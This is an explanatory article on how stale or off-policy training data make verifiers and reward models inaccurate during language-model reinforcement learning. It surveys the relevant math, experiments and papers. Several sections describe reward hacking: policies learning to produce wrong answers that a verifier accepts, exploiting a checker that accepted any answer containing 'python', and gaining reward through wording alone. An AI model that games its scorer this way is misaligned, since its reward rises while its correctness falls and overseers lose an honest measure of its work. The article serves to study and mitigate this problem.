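# Off-policy data in training verifiers and reward models for language model reinforcement learning

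## Policies, verifiers and what "off-policy" means here

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. For some tasks, a few lines of code can compute the score. For many others, the score comes from a second model, a verifier or reward model (both called "scorers" here), which was itself trained on examples.

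Those examples are responses that a model wrote. They are on-policy scorer data if the current policy wrote them, and off-policy scorer data if anything else did, such as a weaker model or an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). The difference matters because the policy changes during training, and a scorer fitted to its earlier responses can score its current ones inaccurately.

### The training loop

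One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch. Each response is a rollout.
2. The scorer assigns each rollout a number.
3. The trainer uses these numbers to update the policy.
4. In some systems, the trainer also updates the scorer.

In the third step, the scorer directly affects how the policy changes. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) analyses in detail, the trainer takes each response's score, subtracts the mean score of all responses to the same question and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose four answers to a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The two right answers get +1 and the two wrong ones get −1, so the update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If the scorer mistakes one of the wrong answers for a right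 one, that answer gets about +0.58 instead of −1. Nothing later in the round catches the mistake, so the policy learns to produce more answers like it.

Many systems skip the fourth step. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a team fine-tunes a model on example responses, samples pairs of responses from that model, asks people which they prefer, and fits a reward model to their choices. The team then freezes the reward model and begins reinforcement learning. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) keeps the fourth step. In each round, the trainer fits the evaluator to responses from the previous round's policy and then trains the policy against the new evaluator, so the evaluator's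 training examples are still one round behind the policy.

### Four kinds of scorer and the labels they need

An outcome verifier predicts whether a whole response is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) sampled many solutions to grade-school problems and labelled each one only by whether its final answer was right, which takes little effort once an answer key exists. They used their verifier to pick the best of many samples, but its score can also serve as a reward. However, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labelled correct, so the training signal doesn't reflect its errors.

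Where no answer key exists, people can often still say which of two responses they like better. A preference reward model turns such comparisons into a numerical score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

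$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the judge chose, $y_r$ is the one it rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score. If both responses get the same score, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

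The labels come from human annotators or, increasingly, from another language model acting as judge. Each label records only which response was judged better, and both responses may be wrong. Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect. Lambert reports that data under a typical contract arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and that a $500,000 contract counts as small. A team that keeps training meanwhile may receive labels for responses from a model it has already replaced.

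A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a response, so it needs a label for each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) had people mark the steps of model-written solutions to competition maths problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A cheaper method needs an answer key but no annotators. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses neither annotators nor an answer key. A model checks each step several times independently, and the pooled verdicts become the labels.

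Whether step labels stay accurate as the policy changes also depends on who produces them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for correctness (is this step logically sound?) from labels for value (how likely is this step to lead to the right answer?). A step's value depends on who finishes the solution. A strong model may reach the right answer from an opening where a weak one would fail, so a label obtained by counting successful completions reflects both the step and the model that completed it. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore argues that human step labels, though costly, have the advantage of not overfitting the scorer to one particular policy. The human judgements are independent of any policy, but this advantage is limited because every solution in PRM800K came from a single large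 generator.

A discriminator learns to tell whether a response came from an expert or from the policy, so its training data needs expert responses but no quality labels. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a model that reads one expert answer and one policy answer to the same question and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns reward for picking correctly, and the policy earns reward when its answer is mistaken for the expert's. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses the logarithm of the discriminator's "expert-likeness" score as the reward and refits the discriminator on recent policy outputs during training. Discriminators seem especially vulnerable to old data because one of the two classes they learn is the policy's own output, which changes with every update.

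### The KL penalty

A team with a frozen scorer can also hold the policy back, so that it never strays far from the kind of text the scorer knows. The usual device is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$R'(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

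The trainer maximises $R'$ instead of the raw score. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the trainer estimates the divergence by averaging $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples. If the policy is now 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a response, the log ratio for that response is $\log 20$, or about 3. With $\beta = 0.05$, this reduces the reward by 0.15 points, so the response is worth learning only if it improves the raw score by more than that.

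The penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. In the standard recipe, the starting model also generated the responses used to train the reward model, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the text the reward model was trained on. Most RLHF implementations still used the penalty as of 2026.

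The penalty does not solve the problem, though. Ackermann and colleagues credit it with preventing *extreme* overoptimisation, the stage at which the scorer's reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, but they still find that reward models lose accuracy as the policy changes. The penalty also restrains good changes as well as bad ones. A large $\beta$ leaves the policy hardly able to improve on its starting point, while a small one means it can start producing outputs of a kind on which nobody has checked the scorer.

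### Two meanings of "off-policy"

In most of the literature, "off-policy" describes the data used to update the *policy*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish on-policy from off-policy learning by the source of those data in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. On-policy learning uses responses sampled from the current policy, and off-policy learning uses data from any other source, such as expert demonstrations, a teacher model's outputs or replayed responses from earlier policies.

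Much of the engineering work on this first meaning concerns asynchronous training. Some responses take far longer to generate than others, and a synchronous system leaves hardware idle until the slowest one finishes. An asynchronous system generates and trains at the same time, so the policy has often been updated by the time a response reaches the trainer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, define the lag as the trainer's current version number minus the version that generated the response, averaged over the response's tokens. In their runs, a higher permitted lag slowed early learning, most visibly at a limit of 8 updates. *DORA* (2026) reports a pass rate of 58.9% for fresh responses and 55.6% for responses one version old, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty, because hard problems take longer to answer and so collect more lag. This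 comparison concerns the quality of the responses, not the speed of learning from them, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding. With suitable corrections, training seems to tolerate quite large lags. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, report gains that persist at 64 updates.

These corrections either reweight a rollout by how much more or less probable it has become under the current policy or discard it, but they don't fix errors in its score. Li and colleagues state explicitly that their method leaves the reward computation unchanged. If the score is wrong, even a perfect correction gives an accurate estimate of the wrong update.

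Asynchronous training can also cause the value model to become outdated, which is easy to confuse with a stale scorer. The value model, or critic, predicts how much reward a half-finished response will eventually earn. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrects the value model's bias towards the older policy that generated the data. But the value model predicts the rewards the scorer will give, so even a perfectly up-to-date one will reproduce the scorer's mistakes.

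The second meaning of "off-policy" concerns the data that train the *scorer*. Ackermann and colleagues draw the same distinction between the familiar corrections, which account for the policy's change when updating the policy, and their own, which accounts for it when fitting the reward model. A run can be far off-policy in this second sense even when the policy trains only on fresh rollouts. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 updates. Before it begins, annotators compare pairs of responses from the starting model, version 0, and the team fits a reward model to their choices and freezes it. The policy then generates new rollouts for every update, and the trainer uses them immediately and discards them.

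| Updates made so far | Version that wrote the current rollouts | Lag of the rollouts | Version that wrote the scorer's examples | Age of the scorer's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The run is on-policy throughout by the first definition, but only at the very start by the second. The opposite could also happen if an asynchronous system trained its policy on rollouts 8 updates old while refitting its scorer on the newest outputs available.

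The verifier's own feedback can cause the drift in the last column. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that revises its reasoning after the verifier identifies a faulty step. The revised reasoning no longer comes from the distribution on which the verifier was trained.

Age counts updates, so it does not measure how much the policy has changed. Li and colleagues observe that a long rollout can span several updates while the policy still assigns much the same probabilities to its tokens. A scorer's examples could presumably stay fresh through many small updates in the same way. The term "on-policy" also varies in meaning, and people who collect preference data use it more loosely than people who write training algorithms. Lambert explains that for preference data the term means only that the responses came from the current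 family of models, so a technical report may describe its preference data as on-policy when a previous checkpoint generated all of it.

### Where off-policy scorer data come from

Earlier checkpoints of the same model are probably the mildest source of off-policy data. Their responses tend to resemble the current policy's in style and habits, and the team has the weights of both versions, so it can calculate the probability of any response under each. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting method depends on these probabilities.

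A team may instead use a weaker model, perhaps a smaller one that takes less compute to sample from, but its mistakes may be too easy to spot. Similarly, when collecting PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues considered human feedback on solutions with obvious errors less valuable, so they preferred to show labellers solutions that were likely to fool their best reward model, which they retrained several times during collection.

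Off-policy responses can also come from unrelated or stronger models. Popular public preference datasets pool completions from many models, and Lambert points to research in which data from the team's own model worked better for RLHF than such pools. Many newcomers download a finished reward model instead of collecting data. One of these, Skywork-Reward, was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. The concept of age doesn't apply to these examples for a team that downloads the model, because the team's policy wrote none of them. Responses from a stronger model may also contain few of the mistakes the policy makes. In a discriminator, by contrast, the expert half of the data is off-policy on purpose, and only the half that represents the policy can go stale.

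### When the question disappears, and when it returns

Some tasks need no learned scorer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as symbolic alternatives. These rule-based checkers have no training data that could be off-policy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that using them removes the concern about distribution shift, and its experiments drop the KL penalty, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

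*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found, however, that rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers, and do so more as the policy gets stronger. A fixed rule can therefore also work less well for a later policy than for an earlier one, but here someone has to rewrite the rule, because fresh data won't help. Learned verifiers were not a safe replacement in that study. They were more accurate on a fixed test set, but a policy could exploit them more easily during training.

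The question comes up again wherever nobody can write a rule for checking the answer. A proof checker can verify a proof in a formal language, but a proof in ordinary English has no final answer to compare with a key, so a person or a model must judge the argument. Cai and colleagues name analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as tasks where the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. Human preference is the clearest case, since people's choices are themselves the standard. When an agent acts over many steps, its individual actions may be hard to judge even if the end result can be checked. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often not clear-cut, and that process reward models must estimate it from the eventual outcome.

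Many systems combine the two approaches, for instance by running a program's unit tests and then using a learned judge to score its style or safety. Only the judge has training data that can become outdated as the policy changes.

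## Three ways a verifier can be wrong for a later policy

A frozen scorer gives the same response the same score throughout training, but it can still become less accurate for three reasons. The policy may start to write responses that the scorer scores inaccurately. The share of correct responses may rise, so that answers scored at 50% are now correct more than half the time. And the right label for a piece of text may change if the label describes what the policy would write next.

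### The responses change

Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. For example, readers who preferred one summary to another last month still do, but the policy now writes different summaries.

Ackermann and colleagues show why this can harm a frozen reward model however many labels a team collects beforehand. Write $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on labelled pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. With unlimited comparisons of responses from the starting policy $\pi_1$, the team arrives at the parameters $\theta^{\circ}$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_1}$. Later in training the policy is $\pi_i$, and the trainer needs the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}$. Because $\theta^{*}$ has the lowest possible loss on the later policy's responses, $\theta^{\circ}$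 cannot do better there:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ}) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{*})$$

The two sides are certain to be equal only while $\pi_i = \pi_1$, which is normally true only at the first update. More labels from the starting policy don't close the gap, because they only bring the estimate closer to $\theta^{\circ}$. The error affects the policy's updates, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and computation.

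For example, suppose a reward model can only score a summary as a linear function of its length, and readers prefer summaries of about 100 words. The starting policy writes 40 to 80 words, where longer is better, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy to 150 words and beyond, where the best-fitting line slopes downwards. More comparisons of short summaries would not correct this, because they would also fit an upward slope.

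Ackermann and colleagues also bound the extra loss. With unlimited data, their bound becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ}) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{*}) \;\leq\; \big[\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ}) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_1}(\theta^{\circ})\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}^{\pi_1}(\theta^{*}) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{*})\big]$$

The first bracket is how much worse the old fit does on new responses than on old ones. The second is how much worse the new fit does on old responses than on new ones. Both are large in the toy case because each line fits only the responses it was trained on. An upper bound can't prove that the gap is large, but it does show that collecting more old data doesn't guarantee a small one.

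The gap vanishes if two conditions both hold. The first is that the scorer is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true judgement exactly. The parameters that do so are best for every policy, and $\theta^{\circ}$ is as good as $\theta^{*}$. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove for one family of regression methods that an ordinary fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and that this approximation depends on the inputs only when the model is misspecified. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of well-specified problems, an ordinary fit to the old data alone achieves the best possible error rate.

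The other condition is that the old data cover the new outputs. If the starting policy never writes 150-word summaries, many curves fit its data equally well but disagree at 150 words. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model meets this condition in principle, because it gives every possible response a probability above zero. But a finite dataset can still contain very few examples of a rare response. Their language experiments used 278,496 pairs of responses, and a kind of response that the starting policy writes once in 100,000 attempts would appear in a dataset of that size five or six times.

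It is uncertain how often real scorers are well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human judgement generally lies outside what a reward model can represent, while Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that larger models come closer to the well-specified case. This source of error should therefore shrink as scorers grow. In the clearest demonstration of it, Ackermann and colleagues trained a network with only four hidden units on a bumpy two-dimensional reward function. The network's accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. The experiment establishes the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the error would be in a scorer with billions of parameters.

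### The share of correct responses changes

Training is supposed to make correct answers more common, and this alone changes how reliable a verifier's verdicts are. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 100 answers at the start of training and at two possible later stages.

| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong and rejected | Share of accepted answers that are right | Share of wrong answers rejected |
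|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% correct | 18 | 16 | 64 | 53% | 80% |
| 70% correct, same error rates | 63 | 6 | 24 | 91% | 80% |
| 70% correct, 60% of wrong answers accepted | 63 | 18 | 12 | 78% | 40% |

The verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, rises from 53% to 91% although the verifier has not improved. In the last row, the verifier catches only half as large a share of the errors as before, yet its precision is 78%, still well above the original 53%. A team that tracked only precision would conclude that the verifier had improved.

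The policy meanwhile learns more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that if a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers equals the difference between the rates at which the verifier accepts them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so this difference is all that the policy can learn from. It falls from 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the first row to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the last, even though precision rises.

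A verifier that outputs a probability can also become miscalibrated when the policy's share of right answers changes. Such a verifier is calibrated if, among the answers it scores at 0.8, 80% are right. Suppose it gives an answer a score of 50% when 20% of all answers are right, which is prior odds of 1 to 4. If a later policy gets 70% right, the prior odds are 7 to 3, about nine times higher. By Bayes' rule, the same evidence should now give a probability of about 90%, so the frozen verifier's score of 50% is much too low. This happens because the verifier can't distinguish some right answers from wrong ones, and a larger share of those answers are now right. If nothing else has changed, the verifier still ranks the answers in the correct order, and a small set of fresh labels is enough to recalibrate it.

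A recent experiment fits this account in both directions. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated a judge on 1,024 answers to maths problems, 36% of them right, and then froze it. They used it to train a policy that already solved 72% of a held-out test, and the judge's scores were slightly too low on the policy's answers to a broad set of problems. In another run, they kept only problems that the policy mostly failed, and the scores were too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of answers were right. Hard problems are probably also harder to judge, so the base rate may not explain the whole error.

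### The right label changes

Many process reward models learn value labels, which depend on the model that finishes the solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes these labels as estimates of a partial solution's success probability under a given model. That probability changes when the policy does, so a scorer trained on labels from an earlier policy predicts that policy's success probability instead of the current one's.

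Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two terms. Let $c$ be a problem with a partial solution, $r(c)$ the scorer's output and $q^{\pi}(c)$ the true success probability under policy $\pi$. The completions that supplied the training labels came from $\pi_1$, and the policy now in use is $\pi_2$:

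$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) \;=\; \underbrace{r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)}_{\text{the scorer's own error}} \;+\; \underbrace{q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)}_{\text{the change of policy}}$$

Suppose that from the same partial solution, a strong model finishes correctly 80% of the time and a weak model 30%, and that a scorer trained on the strong model's completions outputs 85%. That score is 55 points too high for the weak model. Five of those points are error in estimating the strong model's success rate, which better training could remove. The other 50 are the difference between the two models' success rates, and would remain even if the scorer's estimate for the strong model were perfect.

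Qiao and colleagues tested this case by pairing a scorer built on an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with a weaker 2-billion-parameter policy. They had the policy complete each partial solution 16 times and compared its success rate with the score. The scores were too high on average. The bias was larger on a dataset the scorer had not seen in training, but the scorer's own error could also have contributed there.

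They worry that a strong model's labels will overestimate a weaker policy. In reinforcement learning the policy normally improves, so an old scorer tends to underestimate it instead. The scorer can also rank two steps in the wrong order. Suppose a problem can be solved by either a long enumeration or a clever substitution. The early policy finishes correctly 50% of the time after starting the enumeration and 20% after starting the substitution. The later policy does so 60% and 90% of the time. A scorer fitted to the early policy still gives the enumeration the higher score.

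How much this matters depends on how the trainer uses the scores. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that the advantage function of *any* policy is a valid process reward, because it leads to the same optimal policy as rewarding final outcomes. A step's advantage is the policy's success probability after the step minus its average success probability before it. If the early policy chose between the two methods equally often, its average before choosing was 35%. Starting the substitution therefore earns −15 points, and the steps that take it from 20% to a correct answer earn 80, for a total of 65. The enumeration earns 15 and then 50, which is also 65. An outdated advantage delays some of the reward without changing the total for a correct solution. The same paper proves that using raw success probabilities as rewards does not have this guarantee and can produce a worse policy.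 A real scorer only estimates the advantage, so its estimation errors remain.

The correct output for a discriminator also changes as the policy changes. Suppose experts write a certain response 2% of the time and the policy writes it 0.5% of the time. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert and policy responses, the probability that this one came from an expert is 80%. Once the policy also writes it 2% of the time, the correct probability is 50%, and a discriminator fitted earlier gives the response too high a reward.

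### The argument for on-policy scorer data

All three changes suggest training the scorer on the current policy's outputs. The general case for doing so rests on four claims:

1. A scorer is reliable only near the data that trained it.
2. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those data.
3. Optimisation steers the policy towards the scorer's errors in particular.
4. Fresh data from the current policy repair the scorer.

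#### Are scorers reliable only near their data?

Some frozen scorers deteriorate. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports that agreement between a frozen verifier and an outside panel of judges fell sharply as an image-generating policy drifted from its starting point.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is the best counterexample. They calibrated it on answers from four models, none of which was the policy it later scored. The judge's probabilities missed the true accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote in 100 updates on the broad problem set. The mean reward it gave never exceeded the policy's accuracy. The resulting policy solved 76.8% of the held-out test, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key.

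So a broadly trained scorer can judge a policy it has never seen, at least for a while. But this scorer had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and 100 updates is a short run. It was also less reliable on code, where only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the limits of what a model can tell by reading a program without running it. Reliability seems to depend on whether the scorer is capable of judging the new outputs, and their resemblance to its training data is only a rough guide to that.

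#### Does the policy move far enough to matter?

Reinforcement learning may change a model less than expected. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that, among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the original model in KL divergence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise treats a base model and its fine-tuned version as close at most token positions. If the policy changes little, the scorer's old training data should remain suitable.

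However, small changes add up over a long response. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, it reaches 10 over a 1,000-token response. A typical response from the new policy is then about 22,000 times as probable under that policy as under the old one. A few changed tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, but it could still move the model too far for a narrow scorer to stay accurate.

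#### Why optimisation makes the shift worse

In reinforcement learning, a scorer's mistakes affect which responses it has to score later, because its scores determine which responses become more common. In ordinary distribution shift, the new inputs don't depend on the model's mistakes. For example, a hospital that adopts a diagnostic system from elsewhere will have different patients, but nobody selects them for being misdiagnosed.

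Selecting responses with high scores turns even random error into overestimation, because it favors positive errors as well as quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If quality and noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average error across all responses is zero, but responses that score 2 have an average true quality of 1 and an average error of 1.

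Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce them. This is how the verifier in the table above could go from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% without any change to its parameters. The wrong answers that it rejects become rarer, and those that it accepts become more common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process for a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that it accepts and $w$ the wrong share of those accepted answers, which is one minus precision. The share of all answers that are right is then $a(1-w)$. At any moment, reward rises while correctness falls if

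$$a\,\dot{w} \;>\; (1-w)\,\dot{a} \;>\; 0$$

where a dot marks the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost because accepted answers are increasingly wrong ones, and the middle is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share rises from 20% to 40%, the average reward goes up by 0.1 and the share of right answers drops from 40% to 36%.

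Moya and colleagues also derive when the wrong share grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of right answers, of wrong but accepted answers, and of rejected answers. The wrong share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; w\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $w$ if the directions stay the same. This creates a feedback loop, absent from ordinary distribution shift, in which the next update favours wrong answers more strongly when they already account for more of the policy's reward.

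The damage may appear only after real improvement. In an exact model with five possible outputs, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assigns overly high scores to two rare, poor outputs. As optimisation gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted curves for language models that also rise and then fall. It used a gold reward model in place of human judgement and measured the extent of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy.

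One objection is that policies exploit only some verifier errors. In experiments covered by Gupta and Joshi, the effect depended heavily on the kind of error. A policy trained with rewards flipped for 40% of questions still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But when a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", accuracy on an arithmetic task fell from 86% to under 1%. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that took effect only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward.

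A verifier may also be wrong about outputs that the starting policy almost never writes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in a simplified setting that such errors have a negligible effect on training, but this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. For one choice of constants, the policy is guaranteed to stay within 1% of where correct rewards would have taken it if the misjudged outputs start with a combined probability below about 1 in 2 million. Doubling the training time lowers that limit to about 1 in 50 billion. Some errors even help, because a score that is too low for a mediocre but common answer can stop the policy from settling on it.

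Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the size of the rarest errors also matters. If errors are independent of quality and extreme ones are very rare (a light-tailed distribution), true quality can keep rising as the trainer relaxes the KL penalty. This agrees with the normal example, where quality still improves by half a point for each point of score. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, with extreme errors less rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward from occasional, hugely overrated outputs. This can happen with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no gain in quality, so the KL penalty does not prevent it. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

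Optimisation therefore amplifies only errors that the policy can reach and that earn more reward than real improvement. Moya and colleagues' first term leads to the same conclusion, because it can be negative enough to make the wrong share shrink.

#### Do fresh data repair the scorer?

Training a verifier on fresh outputs helps only if their labels contain new information. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, training ran for five rounds of 2,000 steps, and after each round the verifier learned from the current policy's samples, which it had labelled itself. Its agreement with the outside panel recovered briefly each time and then decayed, and the peak fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

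Accurate labels may not be enough either, because an improved policy no longer makes some of the mistakes that the verifier must recognise. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider answers that must meet two requirements, such as having the right format and the right number, and a verifier that checks only the format. A team tests this verifier on fresh outputs by asking how often it ranks a fully correct answer above an incorrect one, a measure called AUC. Let $m$ be the share of incorrect answers whose format is already right. A perfect format checker always wins against badly formatted answers and can only guess against the rest, so its AUC is

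$$(1-m)\cdot 1 + m\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} \;=\; 1-\tfrac{m}{2}$$

On grade-school maths problems, training raised $m$ from 0.16 to 0.96, and the AUC of a perfect checker fell from 0.92 to 0.52. The AUC fell because the policy had almost stopped making format errors, not because the checker had become worse.

Retraining on fresh outputs in response to the low figure can ruin a working verifier, because those outputs contain hardly any format errors to learn from. In a test on emotion-labelled text, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a verifier on correctly labelled data that included only eight examples of the failure it was meant to detect. It detected that failure with an AUC of 0.545, close to guessing. In a further study on heart recordings, retraining on fresh outputs made verifiers worse at catching failures from other generators and led to more violations downstream. Keeping examples of the old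 failures in the retraining data prevented the damage.

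## What verifiers learn from weak and early outputs

A verifier learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. If a weak model wrote those answers, many of the wrong ones have visible flaws, such as contradicting themselves, getting simple sums wrong or stopping before giving an answer in the requested format. A verifier can reach a low training loss by spotting these flaws, without learning to check the reasoning. A stronger model makes fewer of these mistakes, so more of its wrong answers look like right ones.

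Suppose 80 of every 100 wrong answers from a weak model have a visible flaw, and a verifier rejects exactly those 80. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 80%. If only 15 of every 100 wrong answers from a later policy have such a flaw, an example of covariate shift, the same verifier's true negative rate drops to 15%.

The 20 wrong answers without visible flaws still add to the training loss, so a large verifier with plenty of examples should learn more than the flaws, while a small one with few examples may learn little beyond them. If this account is right, the damage should shrink as verifiers and their datasets grow.

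Scorers seem to rely on surface form. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which GRPO trained a policy against a process reward model, and rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in reward. Rephrasing shouldn't change whether an argument is valid, so much of the gain probably came from wording. The experiment doesn't show whether weak training data caused the problem.

### Strong models' errors are harder to catch

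Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how a model's strength affects how easily other models catch its mistakes. They used 15 language models, 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both a generator and a verifier, giving 225 pairs. The generators answered 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, 64 times each. The verifiers then judged eight answers per problem from each generator, half right and half wrong where possible. Each verifier worked without an answer key, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

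The generator's strength had little effect on how often verifiers accepted correct answers. Acceptance was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators. But the true negative rate fell substantially as generators got stronger, in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. In maths, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

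A drop of this size would leave a GRPO policy with much less to learn from. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right answers from both generators, its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would differ by 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63 for the weaker generator and 0.95 − 0.83 = 0.12 for the stronger one, about a fifth as much.

Zhou and colleagues computed the true negative rate only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so that strong models' errors would not seem harder to catch merely because they came from harder problems. They also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the true negative rate, and difficulty mainly made verifiers reject correct answers.

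To find out why verifiers accept strong generators' wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model check wrong answers for self-contradictions and basic mathematical mistakes. The share of wrong answers with these surface errors fell as generators got stronger. In the cases they examined by hand, strong generators often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The surface-cue account predicts this pattern, but the evidence is correlational. Adding contradictions to a strong generator's wrong answers, or removing them from a weak generator's, would test the account more directly.

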